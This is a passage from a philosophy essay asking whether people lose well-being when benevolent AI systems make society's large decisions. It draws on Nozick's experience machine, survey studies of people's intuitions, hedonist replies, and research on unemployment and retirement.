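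### How a consumption-based score rates the tank

Flow utility doesn't measure feelings, so the experience machine is not a direct counterexample to it. But the formula gives odd scores to people in the tank. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's average. If a company charges ten times today's average consumption for a life of bliss, its customers score 6.9, the same as people in World B. A neighbour who stays outside and consumes twice today's average scores 6.5. If friendly aliens supply the tank free, and a person in it consumes only liquid food worth a tenth of today's average, she scores −3, which is far worse than death, even though she feels exactly as wonderful as the paying customers.

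An economist could fairly reply that the sum should include free services, valued at what people would pay for them. But someone who would refuse the machine would pay nothing for it, however good it would make her feel. With this correction, the score follows people's preferences rather than their feelings.

Nozick's argument therefore threatens one particular defence of the score, that higher consumption makes people feel better and feeling better is all that counts. Economists who treat consumption as a stand-in for satisfied preferences can agree with Nozick about the tank. Most people want real friends and real achievements, and the tank would deny them both. (Bramble thinks the case is awkward for preference-satisfaction theory too, because people who would happily plug in still seem to be making a mistake.)

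The argument also doesn't show how much reality is worth. Nozick wonders whether happiness might still make up most of a life's value and asks how anyone could estimate the percentages, but he offers no estimate himself.

### Matching the machines to World B

| | What it supplies | What a person misses | Whether people in World B miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience machine | Any experience | Real actions, real company, true beliefs | Mostly no |
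| Transformation machine | Any character | The work of becoming that person | Perhaps, if AI systems guide their development |
| Result machine | Any result the person would have produced | Her own part in producing it | Partly, because AI systems make the large decisions |

The experience machine takes away many things at once, but people in World B keep most of them. They have real friends, know who runs their society, and can climb real mountains. Neither of Hawkins's explanations of Polly's loss clearly applies to them. They are not ignorant about their lives, and most of the facts they care about may be as they would wish, except for anyone who wants to make the large decisions herself. Someone who refuses the tank only because she doesn't want to live among illusions has no reason yet to object to World B.

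The transformation machine is less closely related to World B. AI systems in World B choose what people train for, and good training might make people braver or kinder than they would have become by themselves. But Nozick's machine gives people the character they already want, whereas a lifetime under AI decision-makers might change what they want. *The Desire Machine*, a paper on preference-satisfaction theory, describes a device that changes people's desires through minor neurosurgery. It makes them want everything that actually happens, after which they lose any motivation to change things and become lethargic. People in World B need not become lethargic, but in time they might well want AI systems to decide for them.

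The result machine comes closest because it changes the real world and requires no false beliefs. It even covers collective control, because it adds each person's contribution to joint activities. It could cast the nurse's vote exactly as she would have and supply the missing singer's voice to the choir, so the election and the concert would turn out the same. If the nurse and the singer have still lost something, it must be their participation.

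World B differs from the result machine in two ways. The result machine produces what the person herself would have produced, so her aims still shape the outcome. If she would have opened a bakery in her home town, a bakery appears there. AI systems in World B might send her to another town to become a physiotherapist, because she will do better at it. In this respect she loses more in World B. But the result machine also does the work for her, while in World B she loses large decisions and may still treat patients herself every day. Even if using the result machine is bad for people because they no longer act, it doesn't follow that World B is equally bad for them.

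### Friendly providers and friendly rulers

In Nozick's thought experiment, visitors from another galaxy provide the experience machine without conquering anyone, and each person decides whether to enter and what to experience there. This keeps the question about the machine simpler than in the film *The Matrix*, where machines have defeated humanity in a war and enslaved people inside a simulation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises against reading Nozick through the film, because viewers also react to the enslavement.

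AI systems in World B are just as friendly, but they govern. A reader who recoils from World B may worry that the systems will not stay friendly, or may dislike the idea of having a master. Neither reaction is clear evidence that people lose well-being when they don't make decisions.

In *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, Frischmann and Selinger describe a world much closer to World B than to the tank. In their "Experience Machine n.0", sensors and automated systems across the planet arrange people's real lives to produce the greatest happiness at the least social cost, and no one can unplug. People who expect little are easier to satisfy, so the systems might lower everyone's expectations. They might also produce a world of happy sages. In either case, the systems would determine what people want and who they become, which goes further than anything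 in World B.

Frischmann and Selinger would not build it, largely because that would force one way of life on everyone, including future generations. This objection concerns the builders' actions and could hold even if the inhabitants had excellent lives. They put the case to the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, who answered that the greatest possible happiness for all sentient beings, forever, would be worth more than democracy, which he regards as a means to an end. Frischmann and Selinger also admit that the decision would be harder if the only alternative were to leave the world as it is, because billions of people might gain longer and happier lives.

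### From contact with reality to control

To reach a conclusion about World B, the objector needs a case in which truth is present and only control is missing. Imagine two vets, Ruth and Hana, who each spend forty years treating animals in a seaside town. Ruth considered several careers and chose this one. Hana lives in World B, where AI systems assigned her the work and the town for reasons that she knows and accepts. They are equally happy, their friends are equally real, and their patients recover equally often.

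Ruth's and Hana's experiences can't match as exactly as Molly's and Polly's do. Making a difficult choice is an experience, and Hana knows she never made this one. We could give her a false memory of choosing, but then she would be living with a deception again. At best, we can give Ruth and Hana the same total pleasure. A hedonist still has to call their lives equally good, so anyone who thinks Ruth's life went better has a reason to reject hedonism that does not depend on illusion.

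Many people will probably think that Ruth's life was a little better, though the case is much less clear than that of Polly, whose friendships were all unreal. One reason for doubt is that people already use small result machines without regret. Hardly anyone feels that a washing machine is living part of their life for them. Any loss must concern activities and decisions that people value as their own, such as bringing up a child or choosing an occupation.

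A similar dispute has begun over work. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, a guest post on Scott Aaronson's blog, the philosopher Harvey Lederman asks whether automating work will cause an irreparable loss of value in human life. He quotes a comparison from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life meaningless without hunting. We do not think our lives are meaningless without it. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that one particular activity is indispensable. It is less reassuring about World B, because people who gave up hunting could still decide, within limits, what to do instead. But a hunter-gatherer might have been equally appalled by taxes, laws and distant officials, and many people live well under all three.

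Ruth and Hana's case also has the fault that Weijers finds in Kagan's, because Ruth gives up nothing to have control. In the choice between World A and World B, people give up four fifths of their consumption for control. It would be fairer to make Hana happier than Ruth and ask how much happier she would have to be for hers to be the better life. We cannot learn this from people's refusal of the experience machine, because a person can refuse it solely to avoid being deceived.

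## Checking whether people's refusal of the machine can be trusted

Nozick expected his readers to refuse the experience machine, but he did not survey anyone. For more than thirty years, most philosophers assumed that people do refuse it, and for roughly his reasons. Around 2010, researchers began asking students, philosophers and paid online volunteers. Most refused Nozick's original machine, but fairly modest changes to the story could reverse the majority.

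These results matter for World B because the objection to it also relies on a gut reaction. If people recoil from the tank mainly because it is strange, they may recoil from life under AI decision-makers for the same reason. Their reaction would then be poor evidence about well-being.

### Who refuses, and what reasons they give

In August 2012, Dan Weijers handed out questionnaires in four first-year university classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven versions of the experience machine scenario, made a choice and explained it. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2014) reports that 66 of the 79 students who read Nozick's version, or 84 percent, preferred reality. The philosophy and marketing students did not differ significantly.

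Many people who refused the machine gave reasons that ignored the rules of the story. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 percent of those who refused showed imaginative resistance, which means rejecting something the story stipulates. They worried, for instance, that the machine would break down, although by definition it works perfectly. Weijers classed another 10 percent as having overactive imaginations, because they added features Nozick never mentioned or exaggerated the ones he did.

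That second count is somewhat unfair because it includes students who found the machine unnatural, and Nozick also objects that it confines people to a man-made reality. But even if we accept both figures and discard all of those roughly 29 refusals, about 37 refusals remain against 13 acceptances. Roughly three quarters of the remaining students still refused, so misreading alone doesn't explain the majority.

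A harder problem is that the reasons people write down may not be why they refused the machine. Weijers allows that some students may have had a gut reaction and invented a justification afterwards. A student who writes "it wouldn't be real" could have refused because she disliked the idea of giving up her life for another one.

Philosophers have practice with strange examples, but in a 2018 study, Guido Löhr found signs of imaginative failure in 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality, compared with 39 percent of the laypeople who did. One philosopher refused because he or she could not ignore a husband and son. Across different versions of the machine, the philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople's. This makes it hard to dismiss the surveys on the grounds that untrained people don't understand the question.

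### Starting inside the machine

The most discussed rival to Nozick's explanation is status quo bias, an unjustified preference for things to stay as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes some of the evidence that people have this bias. In one experiment, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and then offered a free swap. Random assignment should have given about half the students the item they liked less, but only about 10 percent swapped. In another, two groups of electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Around 60 percent of each group picked the combination that researchers had labelled as their current one, and only 6 percent picked the other group's.

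We can check whether this bias explains the refusals by reversing the story, as Adam Kolber proposed in 1994. Suppose people learn that they have been living in an experience machine and may leave. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality more than pleasure, we would expect most to leave, but if they refuse it because they are attached to the life they already have, we would expect them to stay.

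Felipe De Brigard published a test of this idea in 2010. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man says there has been a mistake and offers to unplug the reader from the machine. De Brigard gave the story to undergraduates who had never studied philosophy, with about 24 in each group. Among students told nothing about their real lives, 54 percent chose reality. When reality meant a maximum security prison, only 3 of 24 (13 percent) chose it. When it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half did. In another version, life outside was nothing like the life they had known, and 59 percent stayed in the machine.

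The Monaco result stands out because half the students turned down reality even though it offered both truth and luxury. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is virtual. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he again attributes the refusals to status quo bias, and now also to risk aversion.

There are several reasons to be careful with these numbers. In a group of 24, a 50 percent result is compatible with anything from about 31 to 69 percent in the wider population. De Brigard did not give any of his students Nozick's own version, so comparing his 13 percent with Weijers's 84 percent means comparing different people under different conditions. The prison version is also weak evidence about bias, because someone who cares a great deal about truth may still prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. Prisoners also have almost no personal control, so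 students who stayed in the machine may partly have been avoiding that loss.

Reversing the story, so that people start in the machine, also doesn't remove the bias. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the bias then favours the machine, because the machine is now the status quo. If attachment to the familiar pushes people towards reality in one version and towards the machine in the other, their unbiased view could lie anywhere in between.

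### Whether holding on to relationships is a bias

Basil Smith objected in 2011 that the students might have had a good reason to stay in the machine, because leaving meant losing everyone they knew. He ran his own surveys in two countries, with a more varied group of people. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) summarises the two designs. In one, people who returned to reality had to start again and form new relationships. In the other, reality contained recreated versions of everyone they knew, so life would continue exactly as before. In a version that stressed starting again, 71 percent preferred to stay in the machine.

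Smith's explanation fits De Brigard's results about as well as status quo bias does. But the friends inside the machine are simulations. Weijers argues that someone who stays for their sake is therefore choosing the experience of company over real company, which is the opposite of what Nozick expected people to want.

This assumes that respondents absorb the stipulation. A woman who reads on a questionnaire that her sister is a computer program still believes her sister is real, and may tick "stay" because she thinks her real sister is in there. If so, the reversed machine meets its own form of imaginative resistance, which inflates the share of people who choose to stay.

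Smith also doubted whether people filling in a form can imagine really facing the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a detached respondent may judge more rationally than a frightened one. This seems right if the aim is to learn how good a life is, though Smith's doubt would matter more for predicting how many people would use a real machine.

### Choosing for a stranger

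Weijers tried to reduce the effect of people's attachment to their own lives by asking them about somebody else's. In his most careful version, a stranger named Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. Respondents say which option is best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on anyone else.

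About 55 percent of the students chose the machine. Secondary reports disagree about how many students answered. Rowland gives 82, but Weijers gives 77 in his own notes. It must be 77, because Rowland quotes 54.5 percent, which is 42 out of 77, and no whole number of people out of 82 gives that percentage.

It is less clear which change to the story made the difference. The slides for a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), divide a gap of 40 percentage points between Nozick's version and this one into three parts:

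- 16 points came from removing distracting details while still asking people about themselves.
- 12 points came from asking about a stranger.
- 12 points came from giving the stranger a life split evenly between machine and reality.

The last figure, 12 points, doesn't seem to hold for the 2012 surveys, where the split history appears to have made almost no difference (p = 0.457, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time). It matches an earlier round in 2011, in which 75 of 124 students chose the machine for a stranger with a split history and 45 of 93 chose it for an ordinary stranger. So tidier wording and emotional distance probably explain most of the change in answers. Distance may reduce status quo bias, but it could also make people care less about whether a life is real, just as they might recommend a dull, well-paid job to a stranger but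 not to their own daughter.

A bare majority for the machine doesn't mean a bare majority are hedonists. Rowland notes that Boris's life in the machine is far more enjoyable than his life outside. Someone could think that truth is good for Boris and still choose the machine because that much pleasure is better. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, argues more broadly that people who answer these surveys are weighing what they would gain and give up, and that researchers should not read their choices as direct verdicts on what is valuable.

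If that is correct, the 45 percent of students who picked reality for Boris are better evidence against hedonism than the 55 percent who picked the machine are for it. Picking the machine shows only that a student thought the extra pleasure outweighed whatever else was at stake. Students who picked reality gave up a lot of pleasure on Boris's behalf, which makes sense only if something else matters or if bias was still at work, and this version was designed to reduce bias.

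### Families in machines, and a pill

In later surveys, Weijers looked at how much relationships matter. He recruited adults in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and checked that they were paying attention. In the story, set in 2062, respondents have already tried an experience machine that offers a more enjoyable life, without illness and with enhanced versions of their favourite people. Of 140 respondents, 42 percent said that accepting a permanent place would be best for them.

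A second group of 101 people read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already moved into their own machines and would never have contact with them again, in reality or in a machine. The share who refused fell from 58 to 32 percent, which Weijers took to mean that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable.

That inference confuses how many people refuse with how strong their reasons are. If many in the first group only slightly preferred reality, a small loss would change their answers, but the same shift would take a much larger loss if most of them strongly preferred it. Likewise, even if 90 percent of people surveyed preferred World A, that would not show how much worse World B was.

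The results also varied with who answered. In the first group, people who were interested in virtual reality, had recently felt depressed or scored as more closed-minded were more likely to accept. Weijers warned that he had tested many characteristics without correcting for their number, so some of these links may be due to chance. They mostly faded in the second group.

Hindriks and Douven changed the technology instead. In their 2018 study, 29 percent of people accepted a brief version of Nozick's machine, but 53 percent accepted a pill that would give them pleasant experiences. A pill is more familiar than a tank, which may account for part of the rise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the pill is also a different offer. Someone who takes it still lives in his own house and knows what is going on around him, but feels better than his situation warrants.

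This makes the pill a poor substitute for the machine, but a useful comparison for World B. The pill leaves true beliefs, real friends and a person's decisions largely in place, yet nearly half of the respondents declined it. Some people must object to artificial happiness itself, or to feeling cheerful at a funeral. Researchers would have to account for this objection before attributing refusal of the machine to its illusions or to a loss of control.

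### When both lives are equally happy

Rowland removed the extra pleasure from the Boris story. In his version, half of Boris's best experiences happened in the machine and half in reality. The machine is safe, and Boris will be just as happy and live just as long whichever life he chooses. Of 81 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, 73 said that Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or believed, against the instructions, that life in the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

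The survey offered only two answers, so a consistent hedonist, who thinks it makes no difference which life Boris picks, had no way to say so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this a mistake that severely undermines the study. Stevenson makes a similar complaint about the earlier surveys by De Brigard and Weijers, which gave people no way to say that they did not know or that the choice was close.

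Rowland replies that people had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. Most wrote that reality matters in itself. He adds that people who saw no difference should have ticked the two boxes about equally often. On that assumption, even if all eight people who chose the machine were indifferent, only about eight of those who chose reality would have been, and about 65 of the 81 would still have preferred reality.

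The reply deals well with the missing box. It works less well against Weijers's objection to Kagan's two businessmen, that even near-certain hedonists should take truth when they lose nothing by doing so. Such people would not split evenly between the boxes, and they might well explain their choice by saying that reality matters. Adding a third box would not solve this problem. Rowland's survey shows that very few people are confident that truth is worthless to Boris, but it can't show how much they think it is worth to him.

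### What happens to control in these stories

The surveys vary truth, pleasure and relationships, but they either barely vary control or change it together with something else. The table compares the machine, or the pill, with the alternative in each story.

| Story | Truth | Pleasure | Relationships | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, with prison outside | Lost | Higher | Familiar people, but simulated | Unclear inside, very little outside |
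| Boris, happier in the machine | Lost | Higher | Simulated | Only seems to remain |
| Boris, equally happy | Lost | The same | Simulated | Only seems to remain |
| Relatives already in machines | Lost | Higher | Simulated, with the real ones gone either way | Only seems to remain |
| Pill | Kept | Higher | Kept | Kept |

In the Boris stories, people in the machine only feel as though they are making decisions. Everyone who chose reality for Boris therefore gave him real decisions as well as true beliefs, so nobody can tell from the totals which of the two they cared about.

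Two surveys by Weijers come closest to testing whether people value real control, because their wording happened to differ. In 2011, he told students that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions". In 2012, he told them that "it still felt like" they did, although they did not really. If people value real decisions, the machine should have become less popular. When students chose for a stranger with a split history, the share choosing the machine did fall, from 60 percent (75 of 124) to 55 percent (42 of 77).

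A six-point drop between groups of that size is very weak evidence of a real change. The true change could be anywhere from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 8. In 2011, 48 percent chose the machine for an ordinary stranger, and that share probably rose in 2012 if the two stranger versions really were almost level. The new wording changed more than control, because it also made people's struggles unreal. The two surveys also used different students a year apart. Detecting a six-point difference reliably would take roughly a thousand people for each version.

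A 2021 study by Inglis comes closer to World B in scale. She asked people at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being plugged into a machine that provides a constant, heroin-like high with no simulated world. Only 5.3 percent called this a good future that we should desire to achieve. But her question invites moral opinions about what humanity should do, and a permanent high removes friendship, activity, thought and control, most of which people in World B keep.

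### A survey that would isolate control

A better test would leave out the experience machine and use two lives in the real world, such as those of Ruth, the vet who chose her own career, and Hana, the vet whose career AI systems chose. Respondents would read about them after both vets had died, so that nobody could worry about what might go wrong next.

Weijers and Nicholls suggest asking people to rate lives from 1 to 10 on how good they were for the person who lived them, which allows ties. They also recommend describing lives very different from the respondent's own. A test of control could also show each respondent only one vet. Someone who reads only about Hana can't add a point for Ruth's freedom as a precaution. But people use rating scales differently, so the researcher would need large groups. With about 175 people per version, a survey would have an 80 percent chance of detecting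 a fairly small difference of 0.3 standard deviations. With groups of 24, like De Brigard's, the smallest difference it could detect with the same reliability would be about 0.8 standard deviations.

The survey should then vary how happy each vet was. As a made-up example, suppose one extra step of happiness raises the average rating by 0.8 points, and having AI systems make the large decisions lowers it by 0.4. Respondents would then be treating the loss of control as equal to losing half a step of happiness. A trade-off like this would be more useful than a majority vote for comparing World A with World B.

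Other versions would check for the biases that troubled the earlier studies. In some, a council of experienced vets would assign Hana's work, to see whether people dislike losing control or only AI. In others, assigned careers would be an old custom and free choice a recent experiment, so that familiarity would favour Hana's assigned career. Respondents would also say separately whether anyone had treated her unfairly, so that they don't have to express moral disapproval through their rating of her life. Another version could let her choose her own career while AI systems run the country, to separate personal from collective control.

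Imaginative resistance would probably be the hardest problem to remove. Many respondents will not believe that Hana, who never chose her own work, could be as happy as a woman who did. They would give her a low rating because they imagine her frustrated, and a hedonist could agree with that rating. The researcher can ask each person afterwards how happy they thought she was, and compare the ratings of those who accepted the description with everyone else's. Excluding the doubters would be a mistake, though, because the people who value control most may also find her contentment hardest to imagine.

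Some respondents will assume that Hana secretly wished she could choose, so one more version should state that she never wanted to. If her rating recovers fully in that version, people were responding to a frustrated wish, and control may have no value for someone who doesn't want it. If her rating stays lower, even among people who accept that she was just as happy as Ruth, neither happiness nor satisfied wishes would easily explain the difference.

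## Scoring by pleasure

Until someone runs that survey, a hedonist can say that Hana's life went as well as Ruth's, since the two vets felt equally good. By the same reasoning, Molly's and Polly's lives went equally well, but most people in Rowland's survey preferred the real life when both were equally happy. Hedonists therefore have to explain why people have this preference if only pleasure counts.

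Hedonists also have a positive argument for their theory. Bramble's *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* bases it on the "experience requirement", the principle that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects that being's experiences. By this principle, if a woman's friends mock her behind her back and this never changes anything she feels, the mockery hasn't harmed her.

The experience requirement supports scoring Molly and Polly equally, because their experiences match at every moment. But Ruth remembers choosing her career and Hana knows she never chose hers, so the requirement doesn't support scoring them equally. Someone could accept it and still think that making one's own decisions is good for a person who is aware of making them. A hedonist needs a further argument to deny that making her own decisions is good for Ruth.

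### Habits formed by seeking pleasure

One such argument relies on the difference between what people care about and what is good for them. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, imagines that tobacco companies add a chemical to cigarettes that makes nearly everyone crave them. People want smoking for its own sake, get no enjoyment from it, and refuse a cure. Their desire is almost universal, but it's hard to believe that smoking is good for them. The desire to live in the real world might be an equally poor guide to what is good for us.

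Silverstein accepts that desires are some evidence about well-being, so he tries to explain away the desire for truth. He uses a psychological theory from the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, according to which people come to want the things that have pleased them before. For example, a student may take up philosophy because she enjoys it, and after some years want to do it for its own sake, even on dull days. Similarly, people learn to want the truth because deception usually ends in suffering.

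Silverstein adds an observation by Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, that people who aim only at their own pleasure tend to get less of it. So people learn to aim at other things and to distrust a direct offer of bliss. Both habits usually make them happier. The experience machine is a rare exception, and Silverstein thinks people recoil from it because they formed these habits in ordinary life.

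The explanation also extends to control, and Silverstein lists autonomy among the things people learn to want because it tends to make them happy. An employee whose manager chooses his holiday dates often gets a worse holiday, since the manager has other things to think about. After enough such holidays, he may dislike having anyone decide for him. In World B the decisions are good ones, so his dislike would no longer protect him from anything.

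Hewitt (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us about hedonism?*, argues that telling people to ignore their practical worries may not stop those worries from affecting their reaction to the machine. Hewitt recommends describing concrete details that would make the worries irrelevant, and thinks the machine might then seem less bad. We could do the same for Hana by describing her cycling to the surgery in March, the old spaniel that is walking again, and supper with friends afterwards, instead of saying that she is content.

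According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Silverstein's explanation depends on psychological hedonism, the view that people only ever pursue pleasure, and people's refusal of the machine is a counterexample to that view. This criticism seems unfair, because on the theory he borrows, people do come to want things other than pleasure, and he says that pleasure need not be the only source of their desires. The encyclopedia accepts a weaker claim, that some people may refuse the machine to avoid the immediate distress of plugging in, much as they put off seeing the dentist. Nobody has shown that this motive has a large effect.

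A more serious problem is that the origin of a desire doesn't settle whether its object is good. Pleasure presumably evolved because it led our ancestors to eat, keep warm and have children. If we traced the belief that pleasure is good back to its source, as Silverstein traces the desire for truth, we might conclude that only reproduction is good for people. Hedonists would rightly reject that conclusion, so they can't dismiss truth or control merely because people learned to want them through pleasure.

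Silverstein also makes the stronger claim that only hedonism can explain why all our desires lead back to happiness. But people might enjoy friendship and independence because these things are good for them, which would explain the pattern about as well.

His argument still weakens the evidence from equally happy lives. A learned dislike of deception could affect how people judge Polly, even though nobody is offering them a machine. Learning of this kind could affect how they judge Hana even more easily, because nearly everyone has suffered from other people's bad decisions.

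Roger Crisp, who made the comparison between Molly and Polly, offers a similar defence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being. He suggests that hedonists treat the belief that things other than pleasure matter as useful rather than accurate. A cellist who thinks only about how much she is enjoying herself will probably enjoy the evening less than one who thinks the music deserves to be played well. This helps someone who already has good reasons to be a hedonist by explaining the intuitions that remain, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to become one.

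### Whether people are judging something else

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think that people confuse what is good for Molly with what is morally good. On their view, people notice that only the real life contributes something to the world, and they report this moral difference as a difference in well-being.

Kagan's example of the two businessmen raises the same suspicion. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, points out that the deceived man's family and partner behave callously, and that disgust at them may affect how readers judge his life. Readers may also suspect that he noticed something, or think him not very perceptive if he didn't.

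We can test the moral explanation by removing the moral difference. Suppose Molly was a solitary stargazer who never helped anyone and left no records, and Polly experienced identical nights in her machine, so that only Molly really saw Saturn. I expect many people would still think Molly had the better life, though by a smaller margin. If so, moral confusion explains only part of their reaction. It explains even less of the reaction to Ruth and Hana, who cure the same number of animals, although some readers may feel that the AI systems wrong Hana by choosing for her.

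Silverstein accepts that Nozick dealt with the moral worry by letting everyone plug in. But Silverstein thinks people may also find life in the machine ugly or unworthy of a human being, and that no change to the story can remove those reactions. James Griffin, a philosopher who rejects hedonism, replied that he wanted contact with reality because it would make his life better for him, not because it would be nobler. Silverstein doubts that anyone can separate these reasons so confidently.

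A rough way to separate them is to ask whether we feel sorry for the person. People seldom pity someone merely because her life is inelegant. Many would pity Polly if they learned that none of her friends existed, which suggests they think she herself has lost something. Fewer would pity Hana, who had real friends and knew how she came to her work. Silverstein's reply seems stronger about control than about truth, because a preference for Ruth's life could well be admiration for a woman who made her own way.

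Crisp, in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, argues that the machine has distracted philosophers from the real question, which is whether anything besides pleasure is good for people, whatever kind of world they live in. He imagines a shared virtual world where people make choices, have relationships and climb a virtual Kilimanjaro. The climb takes as much planning and skill as the real one, and it is no longer obvious what the climbers are missing. To test whether pleasure is the only good, he suggests comparing two people with equal pleasure, only one of whom has a great deal of knowledge.

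This doesn't rescue hedonism, since Ruth and Hana are such a pair, with control in place of knowledge. But a reader's comment under Crisp's post suggests a fallback for hedonists. The reader asked what knowledge could be valuable enough to outweigh a severe migraine. If relief from pain likewise always outweighed control, a hedonist could admit that control had some value and still score futures as before. But many old people put up with cold houses and painful stairs rather than move somewhere warmer where the staff decide when they eat. A hedonist has to say either that they would be miserable in the warmer place or that they are making a mistake.

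### When control costs nothing

Doubts about hedonism create a different problem for equal-happiness comparisons. Buscicchi illustrates it by asking whether someone would rather have a house and health insurance or only a house. Nearly everyone would take both. Their answer shows that they don't think the insurance is certainly worthless, but not how much they value it. Someone who is almost sure that only pleasure matters has the same reason to prefer Ruth's life:

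| | If control is good in itself | If only pleasure is good |
|---|---|---|
| Choose Ruth's life | Better life | Equally good life |
| Choose Hana's life | Worse life | Equally good life |

Choosing Ruth's life can turn out better and can't turn out worse. Buscicchi argues that no theory of well-being deserves complete confidence, so this result doesn't count against hedonism in particular.

Weijers and Nicholls say that choosing, preferring and intuitively valuing are the same in most cases. Caution can't explain a firm judgement that Ruth's life was better, but a survey answer doesn't show whether a person is making a judgement or just being cautious.

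Buscicchi's remedy is to offer people a choice between a large house and a medium one with insurance. If most choose the medium house, they must value the insurance quite highly, but even if most choose the large one, they may still value the insurance a little. For the same reason, Weijers and Nicholls would compare a very happy life in the machine with a slightly happy life in reality. They think we may reasonably reject hedonism unless the vast majority rate the machine life as better. Hedonism would fail this demanding test if Hana were much happier than Ruth and only 60 percent of people rated Hana's life higher. But that result would also count against the view that control outweighs large differences in happiness.

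None of the hedonist replies shows that control is worthless, but they do keep hedonism a serious possibility, especially for control, where people's reactions are already weaker. So it is worth working out what a hedonist would say about World B.

### Adding up the hours

A hedonist can keep much of Jones's arithmetic and replace u(c) with the average balance of pleasure over pain. The total is then the number of people times the length of their lives times how good they feel on average. This scale has a natural zero, where pleasure and pain cancel, so a hedonist doesn't need ū. The woman whom friendly aliens keep in a tank scored −3 because she consumed so little, but she would now score near the top.

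If we score by pleasure, World A and World B can differ only in how people feel. Suppose, for illustration, that we rate each waking hour from −10 to 10. People in World A spend eight hours a day on work and chores, which feel like a 3, and eight on leisure, which feels like a 6, so their average is 4.5. People in World B are richer and spend only four hours on work and chores and twelve on leisure. With the same ratings, their average is 5.25.

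Losing control could reverse this result, but only by changing how people feel. If it made every waking hour worse by 0.75 points, the two worlds would tie. If people resented it for only one hour a day, that hour would have to fall by twelve points, from a pleasant 6 to a miserable −6, to produce the same tie. Adding up hours gives little weight to a grievance people seldom think about, however much it matters to them when they do.

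Control also brings unpleasant feelings, since people worry before large decisions, quarrel about them and regret them later. AI systems that chose well would take away people's pride in choosing well themselves, but they would also remove much of this distress, so World B could easily score higher on pleasure.

In this example, World B's lead comes entirely from how people spend their time. If people in World A also cut their working hours, the lead would disappear, even though World B would still have five times the consumption. So a hedonist can agree that World B is better, as the consumption-based score implies, and still reject consumption as the way to score worlds. For a hedonist, more goods help only if they make people feel better, and pleasure and income often don't rise together.

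### Evidence from people without jobs

No one has lived in World B, but many people have lost work that shaped their lives, or have lived without needing it. Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, reviewed research on such groups. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, and their review covers the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses, among others. (Bales is the philosopher whose division of lost power appeared earlier.)

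The finding most relevant to a hedonist concerns unemployment. People who lose their jobs become less satisfied with their lives, and their mental health declines. Studies of factory closures and mass layoffs support a causal link, since good and bad workers alike lose their jobs when a factory closes. Lost income doesn't fully explain the harm, which also grows as unemployment continues. Yet some research finds that unemployed people's average daily mood is about the same as employed people's. Many people don't enjoy working, and the unemployed have more time for leisure.

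The choice of measure can therefore decide the verdict. If losing control affected people in World B as losing a job affects people now, we would get different answers from different questions:

| What researchers measure | Typical effect of involuntary job loss | What the same effect would mean for World B |
|---|---|---|
| Mood through the day | Little average change | Losing control costs almost nothing |
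| Satisfaction with life as a whole | Falls | Losing control has a real cost |
| Mental health | Falls | Losing control has a real cost |

A hedonist has a principled reason to prefer the first row, because satisfaction with life is a judgement rather than a feeling. A man may feel fine all day and still tell an interviewer that his life is going badly, and on a strict hedonist view that judgement matters only if making it is painful.

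The third row is harder to dismiss, because depression and anxiety are largely matters of feeling bad, and a hedonist has to count them. Average mood might hold steady because many people feel slightly better while a few feel much worse, or because mood surveys miss the worst hours. Either way, even if only feelings matter, a stable average doesn't show that job loss is harmless.

Some of the harm is physical. In a Danish study of factory closures, displaced workers' risk of death was 79 percent higher in the year they lost their jobs, and still 11 percent higher twenty years later. Suicide and alcohol-related disease contributed, even though Denmark has a generous welfare state. A consumption-based score would reflect the shorter lives but not the misery that preceded them. People in World B live as long as people in World A by definition, but anyone trying to build World B could not count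 on that.

### Whether choosing makes the difference

Retirees also lack jobs, and most do well. In one long-running study, about 70 percent had little change in well-being through retirement, 25 percent declined and then recovered, and 5 percent steadily improved. The sample included only people who survived for about eight years after retiring, so it probably missed some of the worst cases. Adults over 60 rate their life satisfaction at 7 or 8 out of 10, close to the American average of 7.7, despite poorer health and lower incomes.

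Chan and colleagues think that choice explains much of the difference between retirees and the unemployed. Between 20 and 30 percent of workers feel forced into retirement by illness, layoffs or caring duties, and they fare more like the unemployed. People who retire voluntarily report better physical and mental health, even after researchers adjust for income, previous health and type of job. These adjustments are probably imperfect, because a man with a bad heart may feel forced to retire when his health is already declining in ways that no survey recorded.

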